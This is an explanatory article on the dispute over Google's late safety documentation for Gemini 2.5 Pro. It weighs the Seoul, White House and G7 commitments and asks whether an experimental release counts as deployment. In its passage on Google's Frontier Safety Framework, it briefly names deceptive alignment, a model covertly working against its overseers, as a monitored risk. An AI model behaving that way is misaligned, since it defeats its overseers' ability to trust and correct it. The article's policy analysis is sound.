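# The Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card Delay and the Seoul Commitments Dispute

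## The release and its safety documents, March to August 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large language model from Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI division. Google released it to the public on 25 March 2025. Ten months earlier, at an international summit in Seoul, the company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which are voluntary pledges about testing advanced models and being open about the results. Google released the model without safety documentation, then published a short document 22 days after the release and results on dangerous capabilities 34 days after it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, which the company says it kept.

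In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), called the model "our most intelligent AI model" and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". He cited its first place on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human preference, and a table of test scores. The model scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from hundreds of subject experts, the highest result for any model working without tools. It scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents.

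Gemini 2.5 Pro did not lead on every test. Three weeks later, Google published the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), with a comparison table in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ahead on SWE-bench Verified, at 70.3%. One OpenAI model led on a test of code generation, and another on a test of factual accuracy. But Google's critics did not dispute the model's standing. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, the campaign group that later published the parliamentarians' letter, called it arguably the most capable model that any company had released by then.

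Much stronger models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's changelog for the Gemini API, which lets outside software use the models, lists the releases of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026. Since 18 September 2026, Google has offered the 2.5 models only to existing users.

### Model cards, technical reports and safety tests

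A model card, which some companies call a system card, is a document in which a developer describes a model's design, performance, limits and safety testing. Customers can use it to judge whether a model suits their purpose. Researchers, journalists and officials read it because they have few other ways of learning which dangers a company tested for and what it found. In April 2025, the newsletter Transformer used biological weapons as an example. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help someone build one, and Google's model was supposedly better than theirs, but without a model card nobody outside Google could tell whether it carried the same risk.

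Google also publishes technical reports, which are longer than model cards and come later. In the April card, Google said it would publish one technical report per model family, with the next due after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also said that separate reports on dangerous capabilities would appear at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". In the first weeks after Google releases a model, outsiders therefore depend mostly on the card for safety information.

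Google labels the stages of a release "experimental", "preview" and "generally available", in that order. An experimental model is free to developers, within tight usage limits. In its *Release Notes* for the Gemini app, Google warns that the experimental 2.5 Pro "can have unexpected behaviors and may make mistakes". A preview adds billing and much higher limits. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025), developers using the free version could send 25 requests a day, while paying customers of the preview could send up to 2,000 a minute with no daily maximum. A generally available model is the stable version, which Google recommends for production use.

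The documents draw on several kinds of test. One is the "assurance evaluation", which Google runs on every model before deciding whether to release it. Staff outside the development team check the model's behaviour, including whether it follows Google's content policies. They give the developers their general findings but withhold the test prompts, so that the developers cannot tune the model to the test.

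For the gravest dangers there is a separate policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind lists version 1.0 under 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement of the Seoul commitments, and version 2.0, the one in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, under 4 February 2025. Two further versions followed, in September 2025 and April 2026. Google explained how version 2.0 works in the 9 May edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The framework covers four areas:

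- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- machine-learning research, where the worry is a model that speeds up or automates AI development itself
- deceptive alignment, meaning a model that might work covertly against the people overseeing it

Google defines one or more critical capability levels in each area, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds mitigations. A model reaches the level for the first area, for instance, if it gives an actor with few resources significant help with scientific protocols, and so substantially raises that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

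Google sets an alert threshold well below each critical capability level, so that test results give an early warning. It runs these evaluations at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, so a new model may come out between two rounds. The threshold therefore has to be low enough that, if the current model stays under it, no model developed before the next round will reach the critical level. This reasoning holds only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly from one model to the next, which Google states as an assumption. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed one in cybersecurity, and the plan included more frequent testing and faster work on mitigations.

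Google runs these tests itself but also uses outside testers. One possible outside tester is the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), the British government's body for testing advanced AI models. It relies on companies for access to their models and cannot block a release. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in the *Fortune* article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. They asked whether Google had also given it Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got no answer.

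### From the release to the open letter

The table counts days from 25 March 2025.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the experimental version |
| 29 March | 4 | Google opens it to all users of the Gemini app |
| 2 April | 8 | Google DeepMind gives *Fortune* its first statement on the missing report |
| 3 April | 9 | Google tells TechCrunch that the model has no card because it is experimental |
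| 4 April | 10 | The paid public preview begins |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes the first model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google expands the card with dangerous-capability results |
| 6 May | 42 | A second preview version replaces the first |
| 9 May | 45 | Google updates the card to cover the second preview |
| 5 June | 72 | A third preview version comes out |
| 17 June | 84 | General availability; the technical report carries the same date |
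| 30 June | 97 | Date of the protest that PauseAI called |
| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI publishes the parliamentarians' letter |

On the first day, the model went to developers through Google AI Studio and to subscribers of Gemini Advanced, the paid tier of Google's consumer app. PauseAI writes that anyone could use it for free from 25 March. This is true of AI Studio, but people on the app's free tier waited until Saturday 29 March, according to Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet*. Google announced the change in a post on X, reproduced in Android Authority (2025), which said the team was "sprinting" and wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". TIME later put the number of free users at hundreds of millions. Google confirmed the wider release in *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025), which described the experimental model as "available to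 all Gemini users".

Google first commented officially on safety documents on 2 April, when a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *Fortune* by email that the company had carried out internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations before the release. The spokesperson said that model cards and a report with more safety information were "forthcoming". Google had still not published a card when *Fortune* ran its story on 9 April.

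On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a fuller explanation. According to TIME, Doshi said that the model lacked a safety report because it was an "experimental" release, and that Google had already run safety tests. Doshi said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that the card would come with the production launch.

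The preview began the next day. Google's changelog lists a "public preview" version "with billing enabled" under 4 April, and SiliconANGLE reported it that afternoon. Google said in its announcement, *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that the experimental version would stay free alongside it. PauseAI's chronology wrongly dates the preview to 16 April, probably because the first model card came out that day with the word "Preview" in its title. The error favours Google because it makes the card and the paid version appear to have arrived together, when Google had already been charging for the model for twelve days.

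That first card had seven numbered pages (*Fortune* counted six, *TIME* eight) and contained no results from the dangerous-capability tests. A Google spokesperson told *Fortune* that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 17 April 2025). Google expanded the card on 28 April to include the missing results. *TIME* describes the addition as a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations.

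On 6 May Google released a second preview and automatically moved users of the first preview onto it. The release came a couple of weeks ahead of plan, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025). That post also mentions an updated model card, but the edition that covers the second preview is dated 9 May. There may have been an interim edition, or someone may have added the line to the post later. The 9 May edition also changed the models' names, which can confuse anyone who compares the cards. The March model, which the first card had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", became "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and "Preview" now referred to the May version. The benchmark scores in the first card had come from the experimental version anyway.

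Google released a third preview on 5 June and said that this version would become generally available within a couple of weeks. It did on 17 June, and Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in *Gemini 2.5* that it was unchanged. Google's technical report, also titled *Gemini 2.5* (2025), has the same date on its first page. The announcement of general availability, *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025), referred readers to the report that day. The report covers Gemini 2.5 Pro together with 2.5 Flash and two older models, and the safety evaluations come at the end.

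In a later *Fortune* article, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the longer report seemed to have appeared in late June, "months after the full version was released". Google's own pages contradict both claims. The report came out on 17 June, with the full version if "full" means generally available, and twelve weeks after the experimental release in March. On 26 June, Google shut down the experimental version and redirected the March and May previews to the stable model.

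By then PauseAI had begun its campaign. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, it called a protest for 30 June and said it expected more than 100 people. The open letter with the parliamentarians' signatures followed on 29 August. *TIME* and *Fortune* both covered it that day but misdated the Seoul summit to February 2024 instead of May.

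## What Google promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit they co-hosted. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text, which is about a thousand words long and has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The UK government updated the page in February 2025 only to add signatories, so the wording was the same when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March.

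Sixteen companies initially agreed to the commitments. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, said the commitments would "help establish important best practices on frontier AI safety".

### The clauses

The preamble contains the only deadline in the text. Each company had to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, which France was due to host in early 2025. Google had already done so with the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

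The companies also kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publicly explain any change and the reasons for it. The parliamentarians did not use this condition in PauseAI's open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), though it might have helped their case. A company that starts publishing its safety results later than before has arguably changed its approach to transparency, and would then owe the public an explanation.

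The companies next affirm their commitment to implement a list of "current best practices". One is to "publicly report" a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. That item does not mention risk assessments. The companies promise openness about those later, in paragraph VII, in vaguer words and with exceptions. TIME and Nolan both merged the two clauses when they wrote in August that the signatories had pledged to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments.

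In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, "including before deploying that model or system" and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The words "as appropriate" do not apply to the assessment before deployment, so the companies promise one for every frontier model.

Paragraph I is much looser about outside testing. Risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and the possible evaluators include independent testers and the company's home government. A company therefore has to consider outside results where appropriate, but the paragraph does not oblige it to commission any. PauseAI's background document omits the words "internal and" from its quotation, which makes the passage appear to cover only external evaluations.

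PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I. It objects that Google published its first safety report almost a month after the release and that the report did not mention external testing. Both complaints are about publication, whereas paragraph I is about assessment. The preamble would better support a complaint about external testing. Its best practices include "internal and external red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for severe and novel threats, without the qualifier "as appropriate". But the preamble does not specify when the red-teaming must happen.

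Paragraphs II to VI cover the framework. The companies promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to monitor how close a model comes to those thresholds, and not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them. They also promise to keep improving these methods and to give staff the responsibility and resources for the work.

Under paragraph VII, the signatories must "provide public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI. They may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share this information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, as appropriate.

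How much a company has to publish depends on what "implementation" means. On a loose reading, a description of its general procedures is enough, and Google's framework would mostly meet that requirement. On a stricter reading, the company has to publish what it found for each model. The stricter reading seems better because the companies promised to assess each model before deploying it and to monitor how close it is to a threshold, and the public would learn nothing about either from a description of procedures.

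The two exceptions do not help Google much. Its representatives told reporters that the model was experimental and that the documents were coming, not that publishing them would be dangerous or reveal secrets. Google also published the dangerous-capability results within five weeks of the release.

The parliamentarians based their main accusation on paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company may work without outsiders, but it then has to say so. This is the firmest of the disputed clauses because it has neither the exception for risk or commercial secrets in paragraph VII nor the words "as appropriate" in paragraph I.

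Still, a commitment to explain how outsiders are involved does not obviously require naming them, and a company could argue that one general explanation covers all its models. Google could point to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 18 April, which describes outside testing in general terms. Its example is an older model, Gemini 1.5, whose testers included "a government body". Readers could not learn from the report whether a government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

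Several things that one would expect in a contract are missing from the Seoul text:

- **A deadline for reports.** The companies did not say how soon after a release they would publish anything, which gives Google a possible defence.
- **A definition of "deploy".** This became important once Google called the model experimental.
- **Model cards.** The only document that the companies specifically promised to publish is the safety framework.
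- **An enforcer.** The commitments are voluntary, and the text gives no outside body the job of checking compliance. Under paragraph VI, the companies rely on their own internal governance. PauseAI acknowledges that no jurisdiction enforces the commitments.

The commitments don't mention model cards, but this omission matters less than the other gaps. In October 2023, before the first of these summits, Google DeepMind (2023) told the British government that Google had created many of the templates "widely used to document AI systems today", and gave model cards as an example. Google would therefore find it hard to deny that model cards were among the "current best practices" it affirmed seven months later.

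### Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was in scope

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI". The text defines this as very capable general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the Seoul definition of frontier AI, by Google's account. In the launch post, Kavukcuoglu described a model that could work with text, audio, images, video and entire code repositories, which is about as general-purpose as models were at the time. He also called it "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks", and it ranked first on LMArena. The definition only requires a model to match the most advanced ones, so losing to rivals on a few tests doesn't exclude it.

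Nolan reported that OpenAI had declined that spring to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. Google does not seem to have made the same argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could hardly have done so while advertising it as its most intelligent model. In August a Google spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" to its safety checks.

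The experimental label also does not affect whether a model is in scope, because the definition depends on what the model can do, whatever its release stage. The label could excuse Google only if an experimental release does not count as a deployment.

### Google's home government

The text singles out home governments among outside parties, as possible evaluators in paragraph I and as recipients of confidential information in paragraph VII. It defines a home government as the government of "the country in which the organisation is headquartered". Google is headquartered in California, so its home government is the US government, as Nolan and Kahn pointed out in April.

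The argument for Britain is that Google DeepMind, which built the model, has its headquarters in London, and that the British press release lists the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind". But the commitments themselves list only "Google", and they should count for more than a press release about them.

The Seoul text does not entitle the UK AI Security Institute to test a model before release, which weakens one of the British complaints. According to TIME, Google said it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release, and critics may well think this was too late. Under paragraph I, the institute could take part as an independent evaluator or as a body that the American government considers appropriate, but in either case only "as appropriate". It could also receive confidential information under paragraph VII as a "trusted actor", though the text does not name it as one.

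This does not affect the complaint about silence. Paragraph VIII refers to "governments" in general, so if Google involved the British or American institute in assessing its models, it had to explain how. Nolan and Kahn had asked about both institutes and got no answer on either, though the parliamentarians named only the British one in their letter.

*Safety Testing* (2023), an earlier document from the UK government, is more useful for a complaint about British access. It records the outcome of a session at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, where Google and Google DeepMind were listed as separate participants. Governments there recognised a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed within their countries, and the participants agreed that such tests should take place before and after deployment. Because this role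 depends on where a model is developed rather than where the company has its headquarters, Britain has a claim to the extent that Google DeepMind develops Gemini in London. However, the statement gives governments the job of arranging the tests, and Google did not promise in it to hand over any particular model by any particular date.

### The White House and G7 pledges

Google had made a more detailed promise about reports ten months before Seoul. In July 2023 it joined other AI companies in the voluntary commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). There are eight, and the list of best practices in the Seoul preamble repeats them in the same order and in nearly the same words. The sixth is the pledge to "publicly report", but in the American version an explanation follows. The companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model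 public releases within scope", and these reports should include:

- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as it can responsibly disclose them
- significant limitations in performance that affect which uses are appropriate
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing of whether the model was fit to deploy

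It is safer to treat the White House pledge as a separate promise, because the drafters at Seoul had that longer version and left its details out. One can still argue that the short phrase in the Seoul text includes those details, since the companies were "affirming" a commitment and the British government said that the new pledges built on the American ones.

That promise supports the critics' case better than the Seoul text does. It calls for a report on each significant "public release", a phrase that fits an experimental model anyone can use more naturally than "deploy" does. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they did not lapse when the Biden administration ended.

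The White House commitments cover fewer models. They apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a model that only equals its best rivals is covered by the Seoul commitments but not by these. It is unclear what "current" means. The White House gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of the frontier, all from 2023 or earlier. If that is the standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily meets it. If the frontier moves as new models are released, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to be more powerful overall than anything else available in March 2025. Google's claim that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" suggests that it was, although it trailed on a few. Transformer called the model "clearly in scope" within days of the release, and Nolan and Kahn thought it almost certainly was.

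The third pledge is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, adopted on 30 October 2023. Google was among the companies that committed to follow it, according to Nolan and Kahn. The code calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems", and its list of what the reports should contain resembles the American one. It covers more models than the American pledge because it isn't limited to systems that surpass the frontier. But its wording is weaker, because it offers "voluntary guidance", companies "should" publish the reports, and the listed contents are only examples.

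Unlike the Seoul commitments, the G7 code has a monitoring system, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) helped develop. Google's answers came out two days after the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Asked how its reports reflect "new significant releases", Google replied that its annual responsibility reports describe its progress across different releases. Elsewhere it said that it publishes model cards and technical reports "regularly", but gave no timetable.

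The White House commitments are the strictest of the three about reports for any model they cover, followed by the G7 code and then the Seoul commitments. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, seems to have seen it the same way. He told *Fortune* in April that the companies had promised such reports, citing the White House and G7 pledges but not Seoul. But the Seoul text is the most explicit of the three about explaining the role of outsiders, which helps the parliamentarians' case.

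None of the three contains a deadline for reports. The White House's introduction comes closest, describing a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" that includes "making the results of those assessments public". A strict reader could take this to mean publication before release, but the numbered commitments do not repeat it.

### The four charges

Google's critics make four different charges, and one could be true even if another is false. Bankston, for example, complained about the first model card's content as well as its lateness, calling it "meager" in remarks that *Fortune* reported. The table shows which part of the Seoul text each charge is based on.

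| Charge | Who made it | Seoul clause | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report at release | Transformer, Nolan and Kahn, the parliamentarians | Preamble ("publicly report") and paragraph VII | How soon a company must publish |
| Too little in the report | Bankston, the parliamentarians | Paragraph VII, and the preamble on limitations | What a report must contain, and how far the two exceptions reach |
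| Inadequate assessment before release | PauseAI ("spirit" only) | Paragraph I | When a model counts as deployed, how thorough the assessment must be, and when outside evaluations are "appropriate" |
| Silence about outside testers | Nolan and Kahn, PauseAI, the parliamentarians | Paragraph VIII | Whether a company must name the testers, and whether it must explain their role for each model |

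## Whether an experimental model counts as deployed

On 3 April 2025, Tulsee Doshi gave Google's fullest defence of the missing model card. As TIME reported, she said that an experimental release was a limited trial and that the card would come with the production launch.

TIME does not quote Doshi on the Seoul commitments or on the word "deploy". But if her explanation is to answer the charge that Google broke those commitments, it has to work roughly like this:

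1. A company owes the public safety documentation for a model when it deploys that model.
2. An experimental release is not a deployment.
3. So Google owed no documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but only until Google deploys the model. The defence therefore also needs a deployment date.

### Google's release stages

Google's documentation supports part of what Doshi said. In March 2025, its developer page *Experimental models* stated that experimental models were "not for production use", that Google could replace one with another without notice, and that it didn't guarantee any of them would become a stable model. The page had nearly the same wording in November 2024, so Google did not invent the category to excuse the missing model card.

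Google says on the same page that experimental models are "available for all users", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the release was limited. It also says it releases them partly to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google", a purpose that Doshi did not mention and that is closer to advertising than to testing.

Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to businesses, has an "early access" stage that is open to testers by invitation only. The table compares this stage with the three that Google uses for Gemini models and includes the usage limits that SiliconANGLE reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025.

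| Stage | Who gets access | Terms | Usage limits for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | A closed group of invited testers | Testers may have to sign a confidentiality agreement | Google did not announce such a stage |
| Experimental | All users | No production use; Google can replace the model without notice | 25 requests a day for developers, at most five a minute |
| Preview | Customers, usually after a public announcement | No service guarantee; terms on production use vary | Up to 2,000 requests a minute for paying developers |
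| Generally available | All customers | Ready for production, with a service guarantee where one applies | Depends on the customer's plan |

Doshi promised the card for the "production launch", but Google's pages are inconsistent about which stage that is. Google Cloud says that previews are for test environments only, unless Google states otherwise, and that generally available products are ready for production. By that definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's production launch was on 17 June, the release date in Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and Google published the card two months before that.

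The launch post supports an earlier date. In it, Kavukcuoglu wrote that Google would soon introduce pricing to let people use the model with higher limits "for scaled production use". Google introduced the pricing with the preview on 4 April, the day after Doshi's interview, and published the model card 12 days later. Google now tells developers that a preview "may be used for production", which also supports the earlier date. If 4 April was the production launch, the card was late even under the rule Doshi had just explained.

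### Opening the model to free users

Google had already widened access to the model twice by the time Doshi spoke. On 28 March, Google (2025) announced in its weekly update on Workspace, its office software, that all Workspace users with access to the Gemini app could also use the model. Free users of the app got access a day later.

In the post that Android Authority reproduced, Google said it took that last step to reach more people quickly. That goal is compatible with gathering feedback, but Google was no longer keeping the group of testers small.

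The remaining limits restricted how much each person could do with the model, not who could use it. Engadget's *Google’s new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available* reported tighter rate limits for non-subscribers, and Google gave subscribers a much larger context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once).

9to5Google noted at the time that Google had not said whether the stable version would also be free or whether free access was only for the testing phase. If it was only for testing, more people would have had access to the experimental model than to the finished one.

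### Whether documentation is due only at deployment

The Seoul text does not contain this premise. It sets no deadline for reports, so neither Google nor its critics can cite a line that settles whether the report was due on 25 March or only at production.

The White House pledge ties reports to a "public release", which covers experimental models too. Transformer quoted that wording against Google in the week of the launch, before Doshi gave her explanation. So even if Google were right about the word "deployed", that would answer only the charge that it broke its Seoul commitments.

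### Whether an experimental release is a deployment

The best textual support for Google's position is in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the edition in force that March. If a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, Google must write a safety case arguing that it has reduced the severe risks far enough, and a governance body must approve that case before "general availability deployment". A footnote defines this as "public deployments intended for production use" that place no significant restrictions on users or uses. The experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro was not meant for production and had usage limits, so it did not meet this definition.

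But this proves little, because the footnote specifies public deployments "intended for production use", which implies that some public deployments are not. An experimental release appears to be one of those. The rule also concerns approving a safety case, not publishing anything, and it applies only to models that reach a critical capability level, which Google says Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

More seriously for the defence, if an experimental release is not a deployment, the Seoul promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it did not apply on 25 March either. Neither did the promise not to deploy a model whose risks are intolerable. Google could have given an untested model to hundreds of millions of people without breaking these promises, provided that it called the model experimental. Google has never claimed this, and Doshi was careful to say that it had already run safety tests.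 It is hard to believe that the governments at Seoul thought they were agreeing to such an exemption.

In the letter that PauseAI published, the parliamentarians replied to Google that the experimental label did not free it from its obligations. They wrote that once anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, it "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define any publicly accessible model as deployed.

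Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared the release in TIME to a carmaker selling a vehicle and asking for feedback when the brakes fail. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Google said it had tested the model first, but it is more useful for showing who bears the risk. A driver might agree to try an experimental car, but pedestrians are exposed to the danger without agreeing to it. Likewise, a warning in the Gemini app reaches the user but not the people the user might harm with the model.

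### Which feature of a release matters

Part of the disagreement between Google and the parliamentarians is over which features make a release a deployment. Candidates include how many people use the model, whether they pay, whether Google guarantees it for production, and whether it is open to misuse.

Payment seems the least relevant. A price doesn't change what a model can do, and paying customers leave billing details, which may make misuse easier to trace. Production guarantees matter to a company building a product on the model, which needs to know the model will still be available next month, but someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need them.

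The number of users matters more, since a larger group is more likely to include someone dangerous. But it is only a rough guide, because a thousand unvetted users could easily pose more risk than ten thousand whom Google has vetted.

Exposure to misuse is the best test of whether a model counts as deployed under commitments about severe risks. It depends on whether people Google has not chosen can use the model, and how much they can do with it. Rate limits reduce this exposure unevenly. They would hamper an attacker who needs thousands of automated requests, but 25 requests a day may be enough for someone who wants help with a laboratory procedure.

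Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, published in September 2025, similarly says that "small scale and private deployments" may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones, though it still calls the small, private ones deployments.

Four cases show where the candidates come apart.

In a closed test with 50 invited users, Google knows who the testers are and can bind them by contract, so there is little exposure to misuse. Under Google's current usage, this is still a deployment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) gives access for "a small number of trusted testers" as an example of a low-risk external deployment, for which Google may skip its usual assessment of dangerous capabilities. The parliamentarians' definition would exclude the test because the public cannot get in. Excluding it seems right for the purpose of public reports, and means that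 the parliamentarians' demand would not stop a company from running small trials without a model card.

Suppose Google charges for a model and admits a thousand customers a week from a waitlist. If payment is what counts, Google has deployed the model as soon as the first customers get in. The parliamentarians' definition gives no clear answer, since anyone can join the waitlist but most people can't use the model yet. The answer could depend on what the waitlist is for. If Google checks each customer's identity and purpose, this is a larger version of the closed test. If it admits whoever is next, it is gradually giving strangers access and should count as having deployed the model.

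From 29 March, Gemini 2.5 Pro was available in a free app with a disclaimer. Free users paid nothing and Google guaranteed nothing, so a definition of deployment based on payment or guarantees would class the model as undeployed. The same definition could count a waitlisted release to a thousand paying customers as a deployment, even though the free app carried more risk. The disclaimer may prompt honest users to double-check an answer, but it does nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. If deployment is judged by exposure to misuse, Google had already deployed the model on 25 March, when any developer could use it for free in AI Studio.

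Gemini 2.0 Pro never moved from an experimental to a stable release. Google's developer page lists an experimental version under 5 February 2025 and shows that an earlier experimental model, from December 2024, was also based on 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has entries for the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but none for 2.0 Pro, and a footnote states that Google released 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model.

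Under the rule that Doshi described, Google never owed a card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model never had a production launch. Google eventually published some safety results for it as a comparison in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, which came out weeks after 2.5 Pro itself. There is no need to suspect Google of evasion, since 2.5 Pro arrived only seven weeks after the February version and made it obsolete. Even so, a company that wanted to avoid publishing anything could follow the same rule and keep calling its model experimental. This is probably the most serious objection to treating experimental releases as undeployed.

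### The case for releasing in stages

Doshi's explanation also rests on the sensible idea of releasing a model gradually. In its answers to the OECD's questionnaire that April, Google (2025) called "a gradual approach to deployment" critical to reducing risk. Google tests a model internally, then with trusted outside testers, and then with a small portion of its users. It also phases releases by country and language. Google gave the example of Gemini 2.0, which it released through trusted testers and in a subset of countries because the model's ability to produce several kinds of output made the results harder to predict.

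Google's staff can't anticipate everything users will try, and it is better to discover a problem when a model has a thousand users than when it has a hundred million. Google also runs these models on its own servers, so it can change or withdraw one that causes problems. If it had to finish a full report before any outsider used a model, it might do less outside testing, which is the opposite of what its critics want. It might also spend weeks documenting a version it was about to replace. The first preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted only about a month.

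This is a good argument for small trials, but Google skipped the stage in which only a small portion of users has access and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to every user of the Gemini app within four days of launch. Google also described the stages to the OECD as parts of deployment, not as steps before it.

The worry about documenting a version that will soon change is easier to address, because Google can update a card after publishing it. Google says in the May edition of the card that it may update model cards "from time-to-time", for instance when it revises a model, and it had already done so twice by then. It could have published a short card on 25 March, covering the tests that Doshi said it had finished, and added to it later. Nor does a card need to wait for general availability. Google published one for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and still listed that model as a preview months later.

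## Whether a late report breaks a promise to report

Suppose Google did deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. It eventually reported, and the Seoul and White House pledges set no deadline for reports, so it is unclear whether a company can break them just by being late.

### The literal reading and the replies to it

In an online discussion of the parliamentarians' letter, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, doubted that Google's late report had broken either pledge, because neither requires a company to report at the moment it releases a model. He thought that if Google had broken any promise, it might be the separate one to assess risks before deployment.

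The rest of the Seoul text gives his reading some support, since the drafters did set a deadline for the companies' safety frameworks.

One participant replied that people who are promised information expect to get it in time, because late information is often useless, and that the natural time is the release. On this view, the literal defence is a kind of trick, in which a company makes a promise that everyone will understand in a certain way, doesn't do what they expected, and then points to its exact words. Another participant added that Google could have stated a delay if it wanted one. For example, it could have promised results within two months of a release, or a round of tests on its best model every four months instead of one for each model.

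The replies seem right about how promises work. When a contract gives no date, British and American courts usually require each side to perform within a reasonable time. The Seoul commitments are not a contract, but if no delay could break them, Google could have waited until 2035 to publish its results without breaking them.

How long a report can reasonably take depends on what it is for. A researcher who tracks how fast models are improving at hacking can wait a few months, but a company choosing a model for customer service needs to know its weaknesses before it starts using the model. Google's paying customers had the dangerous-capability results for only the last eight of the first preview's 32 days.

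Google's earlier reporting is some evidence that it understood the promise loosely. According to Dataconomy, Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, noted as a criticism that Google's previous report on dangerous-capability tests came out in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, during that four-month wait, so it may not have thought it was promising reports on release day. The governments and the public could still have reasonably expected something quicker.

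### Whether a month's delay is acceptable

Stein-Perlman said he would prefer a rule of publication within a month of release to a same-day rule, which he expected would make companies rush their evaluations and force safety staff to work on the wrong things. He also thought public release was a poor moment to focus on, because he believed most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally. A defender of the letter answered that Google's promise was about public releases, and that if nobody held Google to it, companies would learn that they could ignore such commitments.

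The worry about rushing is realistic, because a safety team that cannot move the launch date gets less time under a same-day rule, even though in theory the rule makes the launch wait for the report. Croft, the bishop who signed the letter, was less sympathetic to such constraints. He told TIME that it came down to priorities, and asked how much of Google's investment was going into public safety and how much into computing power. More money would help with staffing, but some tests take time however many people work on them.

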